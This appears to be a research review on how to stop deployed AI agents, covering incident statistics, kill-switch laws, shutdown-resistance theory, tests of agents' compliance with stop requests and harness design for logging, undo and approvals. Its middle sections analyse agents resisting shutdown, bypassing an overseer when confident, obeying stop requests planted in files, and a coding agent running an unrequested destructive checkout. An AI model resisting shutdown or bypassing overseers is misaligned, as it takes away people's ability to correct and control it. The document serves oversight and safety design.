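Identifying the companies that share an agent's deployment does not oblige them to cooperate, and Perez found no law that requires them to help one another stop the agent. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008, required antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers to work together, which they did voluntarily. A participant later recalled that nobody could force a member to act, because the member would leave.

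### How often anything stopped a harmful AI system

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to examine whether people lack the means to stop harmful AI or the authority to use those means. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set before the final results. Excluding cases in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents.

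In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The study counted interruptions as stops, but not withdrawals after the harm was complete. For example, it recorded no stop when a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off access in 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

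In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an available stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. Perez called the gap legal if the technical means existed but nobody had clear authority to use or require them. There were 506 legal gaps and 126 technical ones, but the balance was very different for autonomous systems.

| Kind of system | Share of incidents with a stop | Legal gaps | Technical gaps |
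|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 32% | 5 | 30 |

For agentic systems, the missing element was usually the means to stop. This agrees with Khan's finding that software can accept a stop and still allow an effect to occur, but it is limited evidence about software agents because only six of the 30 technical gaps involved them, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The two models were also least reliable when judging how autonomous a system was and what kind of harm it had caused.

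The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it, and the 80% figure does not mean that four in five attempts to stop AI fail. The classification was also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then rechecked 24 cases with matching answers, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

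The number of legal gaps is large partly because Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as legal, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of reliable screening technology would count many of them as technical. The study therefore gives stronger support for the claim that recorded harms were usually not stopped than for any exact breakdown of the reasons.

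### What the law provides

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Two are Chinese measures, two are Korean acts, and the others are Vietnam's AI law, the EU AI Act and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. The survey leaves out rules for particular activities, such as driving, and Perez does not claim it is complete.

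Of the seven, only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts cover a system that is already running. The Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, but the act does not specify which agency should lead. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. None of the forty documents covers a deployment's servers, computing hardware or power supply, and none specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. The rule that resuming should need more authority than stopping is therefore a design recommendation, not a legal requirement.

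In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require makers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to stop a model producing output, end access to it, suspend an identified pattern of use or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate measure after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in a House committee at the end of November 2026, and Lieu, its sponsor, wanted it passed before the session ended. It covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that reducing a web of connected technologies to a single kill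 switch is "reductive". This criticism applies more to the bill's title than to its graded measures. However, the measures are aimed at the company operating the model, so they would not by themselves halt a harness on someone else's server that had switched to another model. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers a local cut-off technically trivial and a global one almost impossible, though he thinks local ones could have dealt with the incidents seen so far.

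## Whether the agent itself will accept a stop

Revoking a log-in or shutting down a server works whatever the agent does. A stop that passes through the model is less certain because it depends partly on the agent's choices. An agent pursuing a goal may have a reason to avoid being stopped, since it could not then finish its task.

An agent can resist being stopped without having a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so staying on helps it complete the task. When researchers say such an agent "prefers" to stay on, they mean only that it reliably chooses actions that keep it on.

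An agent with a reason to continue might look for another way to do so if one route is closed. Lost messages and software faults are easier to deal with because they have no connection with the agent's goal. A second channel can deliver a stop that a mail server delays, and a developer can fix a tool that keeps running after it is cancelled. Resistance by the agent is also harder to test for, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Perez finds that engineers have made real progress on such resistance but have not reached a robust solution.

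### Learning from interruptions

Training can accidentally give an agent a reason to avoid interruption. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, which gives the robot an incentive to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

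The owner chose the rewards correctly and had good reason to intervene, but the robot learns from the shutdowns as if they were part of the job. Deleting the interrupted trips from its training data would probably introduce a different bias. Software agents may also learn to treat stops as part of the job if their developers score every stopped task as a failure.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover, in which a signal makes the system follow a prescribed routine, such as standing still. They call a learning method safely interruptible when the system's own choices approach those that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such a system does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions.

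Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, differ in this respect because of one term in a formula. Both store an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target that combines the reward just received, *r*, with an estimate for the next situation, *s′*. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

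- Q-learning's target is *r* + *γ* × the highest Q(*s′*, *a′*) among all available actions *a′*.
- Sarsa's target is *r* + *γ* × Q(*s′*, *a′*) for the action *a′* that the system actually takes next.

If a person forces an agent's next action, Q-learning still updates its value estimates using the action it rates best. Sarsa uses the forced action, so interruptions lower its estimates for the actions that led to them.

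Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and the system can choose between two routes. Route A gives a reward of 1 per step, but it passes a point where a person interrupts half the time, and an interrupted step earns 0. Route B gives 0.9 per step without interruptions. If nobody interrupted, A would be worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and B is worth 1.8. Interruptions reduce A's value to at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take B, avoiding the person who interrupts, while Q-learning still values A at 2. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by making it learn from an action its own policy would have chosen rather than from the forced one.

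Their proofs for these methods assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and unlimited time to try every action. They also require the button to fail sometimes, because if every interruption took effect from the start, the system might never explore enough to learn its task. The chance that a press works therefore has to start below one and rise towards it. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, 1% of presses could still have no effect after the system had been in the same situation 10,000 times, although a designer can choose a smaller share. ISO requires a machine's emergency stop to override everything else, so a stop of that kind cannot be designed to fail sometimes. Such training therefore belongs in a simulation or another setting where a failed stop does no harm.

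It is also unclear how far the result applies to language models. Developers usually train them with policy-search methods, which adjust a system's choices directly, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. They also left scheduled interruptions for later work. An agent that knows it will halt at 2 a.m. should prepare for that, but a safely interruptible one acts as if no interruption were coming.

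### The off-switch game

An agent that understands what an off switch does could have a reason to disable it even if nobody has ever stopped it before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when such an agent would do better to leave the switch usable. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the person at the switch, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person but does not know whether the action would do so.

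For example, suppose an agent is considering whether to archive a folder of old emails. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +10 to the owner and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −10. Here the owner is also the overseer, the person who can use the switch. The three choices have these expected values if the overseer always decides correctly:

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
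- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring scores 4 more than acting, because the overseer blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

The result depends on the person's reasons for using the switch, because the agent can learn something from an overseer's decision. If lightning turned the agent off half the time, regardless of what it was about to do, the agent would learn nothing from the strike. Waiting would then be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and acting at once would be better.

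Real overseers make mistakes, so suppose the overseer errs with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. Acting without deferring is worth 2, so deferring is better only when *e* is below 0.4. Above that level, the agent expects to do more good by bypassing the overseer.

The limit on the overseer's error rate, *e*, becomes stricter as the agent grows more confident. If the action is good with probability *p* > 1/2, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only when *e* < 1 − *p*, meaning the overseer errs less often than the agent expects to err by acting.

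| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Overseer's error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

This is a serious weakness for a stop control, because the agent may be confident in a mistaken plan, and its reason to defer would then be weakest when the owner most needed the switch. An agent that was 95% sure of a mistaken plan to delete emails, such as the one compaction produced in Wang and colleagues' experiment, would defer only to an overseer who was wrong less than 5% of the time.

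Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They also argue that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not defer to the child by offering an off switch, because the car's objective is clear and the child cannot judge whether the car is meeting it.

Making the agent less confident would strengthen its reason to defer, but an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies makes worse decisions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between a robot that resists correction and one too inefficient to be useful.

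The model covers a single decision and assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting reduced it by 1, deferring would be worth 5 − 10*e*, and the limit on the overseer's error rate would fall from 40% to 30%. The model also assumes that the agent can learn only from the overseer whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source of information might do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide alone.

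The most important assumption is that the agent aims to benefit the person. An agent rewarded in training only for finishing tasks might treat a stop as an obstacle, no matter how accurate the overseer was.

### Preferences that give an agent a reason to interfere

Because developers may fail to give an agent exactly the right goals, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes the more limited aim of an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Some systems are easy to shut down. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, for example, has no information that people can switch it off and no way to stop them. An agent that understands its situation and has access to a command line may be able to interfere.

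Thornley first considers an agent that can change the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose the chance is 50% if the agent does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent the press and 90% if it tries to cause it. An agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers to shut down will try to cause it.

The proof relies on conditions that seem innocuous: the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and has no objection to interfering with the button as such.

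An agent that was indifferent between running and shutting down would have no reason to interfere. Thornley's second theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. For example, an agent might discover facts and always prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. A short run and a long run can each produce between zero and five facts, so there are 36 possible pairs. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a short run to three in a long one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which makes at most six pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one length to the other and has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

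A useful agent needs some patience, because it must sometimes accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. In the third theorem, Thornley proves that an agent with even minimal patience will in some cases sacrifice part of its goal early on to influence whether the button is pressed later. The fact-finding agent might discover one fewer fact today to affect whether someone shuts it down tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, so having to give up part of its goal does not reliably deter it from interfering.

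To avoid these results, a designer has to break at least one of the conditions. The designer could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough, because developers still struggle to predict and explain what trained systems do. The designer could also build an agent that can't compare every pair of outcomes. It would prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length but have no preference between a short run and a long one.

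*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a small grid. Thorstad objects that the training makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five, but it chooses between the two lengths at random. This is a loss when a longer run would be legitimate and helpful. Part of that loss is intended in a stop control, though, because the designer wants to prevent an agent from extending its own run to achieve more.

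Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorems leave out the effect a shutdown request has on the agent. A dog may prefer to eat something it finds, yet drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, a shutdown request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and defying it. This is a good objection if the agent cares about people's wishes, but a shutdown button is needed mainly in case the agent doesn't care about them or misunderstands them.

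Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related criticism of the claim that most possible goals would favour avoiding shutdown, arguing that facts about most possible sets of values reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad's main target is the stronger claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad does not expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene, and this weaker claim is enough to matter to anyone designing a stop.

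### What tests found and what developers require

In tests from 2025 and 2026, most current models complied with most stop requests, though compliance varied with the model, the task and how clear the request was. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by sending them stop requests during software tasks, and found average non-compliance between 0.8% and 3.6% across three sets of tasks. Rates were generally higher when the models could not verify the sender.

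These rates do not measure how often a stop would fail in practice. The researchers recorded how a model replied to a request that had already arrived. They did not test whether an agent would try to prevent a request from being sent, which is Thornley's concern. They also tested only goals given as part of a task, and a model that had acquired a harmful goal in training might behave differently. Even so, a non-compliance rate of 1% would mean ten failures in every thousand stops if nothing outside the model enforced them.

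In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the code a constitution of sorts for future models.

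The ranking addresses the coffee problem because, if accepting a stop counts for more than finishing the task, an unfinished task is no reason to continue. It also avoids the weakness in the off-switch game, because the model does not have to judge whether the person at the switch is competent. But a written rule only describes the behaviour Microsoft wants, and training still has to produce it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the draft is meant to guide model development from 2027.

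Microsoft also tracks "loss of control" as a capability, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines as an ability to undermine human control to the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This complements the code, since a model that follows the rule in every test may still be capable of breaking it. Developers should rely less on the rule alone as models become more capable.

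### Combining training with enforcement

Training a model to accept stops and enforcing stops outside the model fail in different circumstances, so each can work when the other fails. Training cannot help if the stop never reaches the model, and it may fail if the model doubts the request is genuine or puts the task first. A harness that blocks tool calls, or an effect gate, works in all these cases.

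Enforcement also has gaps, such as a tool that bypasses the gate. An agent that accepts the stop will not look for them, and it can report unfinished work that the harness has not recorded. If that acceptance comes from training, it is part of the model, so compaction cannot remove it as it could the instruction Yue typed into her chat.

The benefit of combining trained acceptance with enforcement depends on keeping them independent. Suppose trained acceptance fails in 2% of stops and enforcement fails in 1%. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together in 0.02% of stops, or one in 5,000. But if the agent can switch off enforcement, it may do so in the same 2% of stops that it doesn't accept, and enforcement then adds almost nothing. The agent should therefore have no permission to change the shared run state, the effect gate or the program that runs them, even if that access would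 help it with its work.

A stop request's sender should also be checked outside the model because the model may obey unauthorised requests. Biyani and colleagues placed such requests in files and query results that agents read, and one model stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Training a model to obey anything that looks like a stop request would let strangers halt it, but training it to be suspicious could lead it to reject its owner's requests. The harness can avoid this trade-off by marking which requests are genuine.

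Developers should test the two layers separately, because a test of the complete system could pass when only one of them works. They can switch off enforcement in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system where actions have no outside effects) and see whether the model accepts a stop. They can then switch enforcement back on, replace the model with a script that keeps requesting actions after the stop, and check that the harness refuses every one.

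## What a stop leaves behind and how work resumes

Even when a harness refuses every action after a stop, the effects of the agent's earlier actions remain, and somebody has to find out what the agent did. A "stopped" message on a screen doesn't show this. The software engineering blog tianpan.co gives the example of a user who sees "stopped" after the agent has sent two emails and added a meeting to the calendar, while a Slack message may still be sending.

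### The report after a stop

The person needs to know which actions finished, which the stop cancelled, which are still under way, which have an unknown outcome, and which scheduled jobs remain. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company stops its agent at 2:05 p.m. while it is emailing forty invoices. A useful report would contain the following.

| State | What the harness reports | What the bookkeeper can do |
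|---|---|---|
| Finished | 22 invoices sent | Send corrections if any are wrong |
| Cancelled | 17 invoices not sent | Nothing, unless they should still go out |
| Under way | The accounts program is importing the 22 sent invoices and should finish by 2:10 | Wait, or cancel the import there |
| Outcome unknown | One invoice, to Harbour Café: the mail service had not replied when the stop arrived | Check with the mail service before sending it again |
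| Scheduled | Reminder emails on Friday, which the stop blocks; five direct debits on Monday, which it does not | Cancel the debits with the payment company |

The direct debits are the easiest item to overlook, because the payment company will collect them whatever happens to the agent. The harness can list them only if it recorded them when the agent set them up.

The harness should fill in the report from its log, not from the model's account of what happened. According to tianpan.co, a model may treat an action as successful because the reply was readable, even though the outside system recorded something different. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) separates four facts that a word like "done" combines: whether an action was eligible to run, whether it ran, whether anyone observed the outcome, and whether the outcome was acceptable. In the example, "finished" means only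 that the mail service accepted 22 invoices, and the amounts on them may still be wrong.

On a phone, the first message has to fit in a notification. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* limits status summaries in its web interface to one line of 64 characters, with the details in an expandable section. "Stopped. 22 of 40 sent, 1 unknown, 5 debits still due Monday." fits within that limit. Tapping the notification should open the full list, starting with the items that need a decision. The notification should not include a resume button, because nobody can judge from one line whether resuming is safe. Joshi describes a similar design for approval requests, in which a user can refuse a request from a locked phone but not grant it.

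A listener cannot skim, so a spoken report should be two or three sentences long: "The agent has stopped. Twenty-two of forty invoices went out, and one more may have. The payment company will still collect five direct debits on Monday." The phone system can offer to send the list as a text. A full screen can list every invoice with its recipient, the time and the mail service's reply. On every device, the harness should give the time of the report and send an update when the import ends or someone finds out whether the uncertain invoice went out.

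### Thirty incidents with coding agents

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) studied how people noticed and dealt with such problems. It covers Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three agents that write and run software. Their users report faults publicly on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

A first search found 137 reports, of which Yan read 16 closely and used 13, covering 15 separate episodes. A wider search found 1,161 reports, and a script ranked them by whether they seemed to describe a consequential action, an expectation of control and an attempt to intervene or recover. Reading the 90 highest-ranked reports not yet coded added another 15 episodes. Every episode had to include a consequential action or change in the agent's controls, and either a crossed boundary or a control that failed when the person used it.

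In 16 episodes, the person noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. In nine they noticed during the action, and in five they noticed after it but before any further effects. Nobody noticed before the action began, which was likely given how the episodes were selected, since a problem that someone catches beforehand rarely has real consequences. Intervention contained the problem fully in six episodes, partially in eight and not at all in eight. In five nobody tried to intervene, and in three the result is unknown.

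These counts don't give rates for agents in general or for any of the three products, because Yan chose reports that were detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. One person did all the coding and did not carry out a planned consistency check. The study is more useful for showing how attempts to regain control go wrong, as in the following three cases.

A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran "git checkout" to reverse its changes. This command can replace files with an earlier saved version, and the agent did not check for unsaved work first. A harness that treated "STOP" as a command would have also blocked the checkout, because it was a new action. The user may well have wanted the edits reversed, but should have been able to see what that would overwrite before deciding.

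A Codex user limited an hourly job to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs. Yan classes this as a broken control rather than a user's misunderstanding, but the figure is the user's own count and nobody else reproduced the fault. If the count is right, the user had set a sensible limit and had little reason to check the job after the first day. The study recommends that recurring tasks show a running count and the next stopping condition, which would have exposed this fault at the 18th run.

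Another Codex user resumed a session after an unexpected shutdown and completed the work. After two restarts, the newer conversation was gone and an old saved state had reappeared with a Continue button. The user did not press it, because doing so might have repeated work with real effects. Yan recommends that an interface show what resuming will replay before it offers to continue.

In a related group of reports, resuming a Codex task made the visible history jump back to an older turn, although the later work was still in the transcript on disk. Yan confirmed in the source code that the program could not read a usage value stored as a decimal (82.0) and so reused a record number, which stopped the display from advancing. The developers merged a fix in September 2026, but it did not repair histories that were already stuck, so the people affected edited the saved files by hand.

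### Recording each action before it happens

Someone looking at a Continue button needs a record of what has already happened. Joshi's card S1 describes how to keep one. If an action could change something, the harness logs it before the tool starts. It also logs each result before anyone sees it.

The order matters because a program can fail between acting and recording the action. If the harness logged the Harbour Café invoice only after sending it, a crash in between would leave no record of the send, and the resumed agent would send it again. When the harness writes the entry first, the log distinguishes three situations.

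| What the log contains | What it means | What to do on resuming |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The action never started | Treat it as work still to do |
| An entry without a result | The action may or may not have happened | Check before repeating it |
| An entry with a result | The action succeeded or failed, as recorded | Use the recorded result |

When an entry has no result, the harness gives the model a stand-in result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Card S1 also allows a stricter design, in which the chat cannot continue until a person has settled the outcome. The stricter design suits payments better because a model can fail to follow the text instruction.

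Joshi tested the card by killing the harness at fixed points and restarting it. The log survived these crashes, but it might lose its latest entries in a power cut because the harness passes each entry to the operating system without waiting for the disk to store it. After a crash, the harness also labels some actions that never started "outcome unknown", which leads to a needless check but not a duplicate action.

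Checking means asking the service that received the request, as with an unconfirmed bank transfer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this reconciliation, with the outcome marked as unknown until the service provides evidence. For the Harbour Café invoice, this could mean searching the mail service's sent messages.

An agent restored from a saved state may also write a slightly different request, which the service then treats as new. The harness should therefore log the exact request with its identifier and reuse both when retrying. An error message is not enough evidence that a retry is safe. In one of Yan's episodes, one component of Codex reported an error after another had completed the change, and the retry created duplicate work.

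### Restarts that revive stopped work

A good log also makes it easy to restart work that somebody meant to end. Joshi warns that the marker a harness uses to detect a crash may remain after a deliberate stop and cause the next start to continue the stopped work. The checklist that accompanies the cards therefore includes the rule that a restart must never continue a stopped turn, though Joshi labels it as believed, not tested.

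When OpenClaw restarts, it sends each interrupted agent a message telling it to check the current state of files, processes and outside actions before repeating anything, and then to continue. OpenClaw does not replay the unfinished tool call. Its documentation warns that "effects are not guaranteed exactly once". The check also depends on the model following a written instruction.

The same recovery applies when someone ends the program by force. If an owner killed every process on the computer, as Yue did, the current version could prompt the agent to resume its work when the program next started. Queued messages could run too. Scheduled jobs follow their own rules for catching up on missed runs.

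OpenClaw has a setting that prevents this. Whoever starts the program can supply a token, a label that the program stores with each piece of work. After a restart, only work with the same token resumes. Unlabelled work does not resume once a token is in use, so an owner who has just killed the agent can still block that work by setting a token before the next start. But the setting is off by default, and someone who kills a misbehaving agent in a hurry may not know about it. It would be safer for the harness to keep the stop in the shared run state across restarts and check it before resuming a task, a queued message or a scheduled job.

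People often stop an agent because they want something different from it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted agents built on six models during web tasks and added to, revised or withdrew part of the request. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new goal. After a stop, starting a new task with a list of completed actions from the log is therefore safer than adding a correction to the old conversation.

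### Undoing and compensating

Undoing an action restores the earlier state, while compensating for it means taking another action to offset its effect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever acts for the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

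An agent's edit to a private file can meet all three conditions. A sent email fails the last one because the recipient has it and may have read it. A correction can compensate, but the recipient still knows what the first email said, which matters if it contained another customer's prices.

In tianpan.co's classification, voiding a pending charge is reversible, while refunding a completed one is compensation. If the invoicing agent charges a customer $80 by mistake, a refund returns the $80, but it may take days, and the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund alone does not show that all the consequences are bounded.

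Compensation can also fail, for instance if the customer has closed the card. The harness should log each compensating action like any other and report to the person which ones worked. tianpan.co recommends that the developer who connects a tool define its compensation in advance, since the model cannot determine whether a particular service can recall an email. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adds a class of idempotent actions, which have the same effect however often the agent repeats them. Marking an invoice as paid is usually idempotent, so if the outcome is unknown, the agent can do it again, provided nobody has changed the invoice since.

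Sorting tools into such classes can be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 real tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 tools above the lowest level, they put 115 at the highest, which covers content sent to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. The review was not independent, so it does not show which ratings were right, but the disagreement suggests that developers should test whether a tool's actions can be undone before a stop report offers an "undo" button for it.

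Even a successful restoration can erase work that someone else has done since. Waghmare and Sufi compared ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file. Putting back a saved copy of the whole file restored the original but erased a later writer's changes. Merging the versions preserved those changes when they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. An undo button should therefore first check whether anything has changed since the agent's action.

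An undo feature should also make clear what it restores. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's "rewind" command restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands or most edits by helper agents. Users can restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the conversation leaves the agent's edits in place but removes them from what the model reads, so the agent may make the same changes twice.

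### Whether earlier approvals still hold

Suppose the bookkeeper had approved all forty invoices and paused the agent instead of stopping it. By the next morning, one of the 17 remaining customers has paid. Nobody has withdrawn the approval, but sending that customer's invoice would now be a mistake.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this authorization decay, meaning that permission valid at one point becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. But when an agent asks for every approval again, people tire of the questions and start granting broad permissions such as "remember my approval", which give less protection than the approvals they replace.

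*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a live coding agent. One session asked for approval to write to a file. While that request waited, a second session got its own approval and saved a newer version. The first session's approval then came through, and its write replaced the newer version. The software had checked the writer, file, operation and permission, but not whether the file had changed.

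The remedy is to store the file's version with the approval and compare it with the current version when writing. In 300 controlled tests, this blocked all 160 writes that would have overwritten newer work and allowed all 140 valid ones, including 100 that had received a new approval after the change. The comparison and the write must be a single indivisible step, because otherwise the file could change between them.

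Zhang and colleagues argue that a fixed time limit cannot replace this check. A short limit rejects approvals from people who took time to think, and a long one accepts approvals that a quick edit has already made stale. The limit could instead depend on how fast the situation is changing. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) tests this in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. It calculates how many steps an approval lasts by dividing a measurement's distance from its safety limit by its recent change per step. If a delay is 2 seconds below its safety limit and has been changing by half a second per step, an approval lasts about four steps.

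Without that rule, between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when given were wrong eight steps later, compared with 0% to 1.8% with the rule. An automatic checker gave these approvals in simulated systems, so the figures do not measure how quickly a person's approval of an email or a payment becomes wrong. The method also requires a measurement with a known limit, which an invoice does not have.

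For the invoices, a version check is the better choice. Each approval should record the invoice, the amount and the state of the customer's account, and should work only once. When the agent resumes, 16 invoices go out and one comes back to the bookkeeper with the reason. An "always allow" permission isn't tied to a particular invoice that the harness could check, so a pause should suspend it until someone renews it. After a stop, all earlier approvals should lapse, because the agent has lost its permissions and restarting it is a new decision.

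The approver's authority may also have changed. When OpenClaw resumes a task after a planned restart, it checks whether the person who requested the task still has access. If not, the recovery fails, and OpenClaw does not substitute another person's authority. It also does not replay a tool approval that was still open when it stopped.

A version check can detect only changes in the data it compares. If the bookkeeper paused the agent because the hourly rate on every invoice was wrong, the customers' accounts may be unchanged. Every approval would then pass the check, and the agent would send the incorrect invoices. The screen for resuming work should therefore list the approvals about to take effect and let the person withdraw them before anything runs.

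## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of a stop

Most of the controls described so far are design recommendations, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes one of them a legal requirement. The people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. This requirement covers only a minority of today's agents and will not apply before December 2027.

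The Act divides responsibilities between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. Article 14 governs how the system is designed, so it applies mainly to the provider. The deployer assigns oversight to particular people, the overseers, and has its own duties under Article 26.

Suppose a software company sells an agent that helps employers hire staff. A delivery company uses it to fill 40 driver jobs, for which 600 people have applied. The agent ranks the applications, emails the people it rejects, arranges interviews by WhatsApp and phones anyone who does not reply. A recruiter oversees it from Slack. The software company is the provider, the delivery company is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer.

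### When an agent is high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if product law requires a third-party assessment before sale. The second covers AI with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

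Annex III lists high-risk systems by what they are for, so an agent does not become high-risk because it has a command line or could empty a mailbox. Applying the list to agents from earlier examples gives the following results.

| Agent | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox agent | Not high-risk | Sorting one's own email is not on the list |
| The shop's refund agent | Not high-risk | Refunding customers is not on the list |
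| The ambulance dispatch agent | High-risk | The list includes dispatching emergency services |
| The driver recruitment agent | High-risk | The list includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates |

The heating agent is harder to classify. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a smart thermostat is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. An agent whose failure could endanger frail residents might be one if product law covers the equipment.

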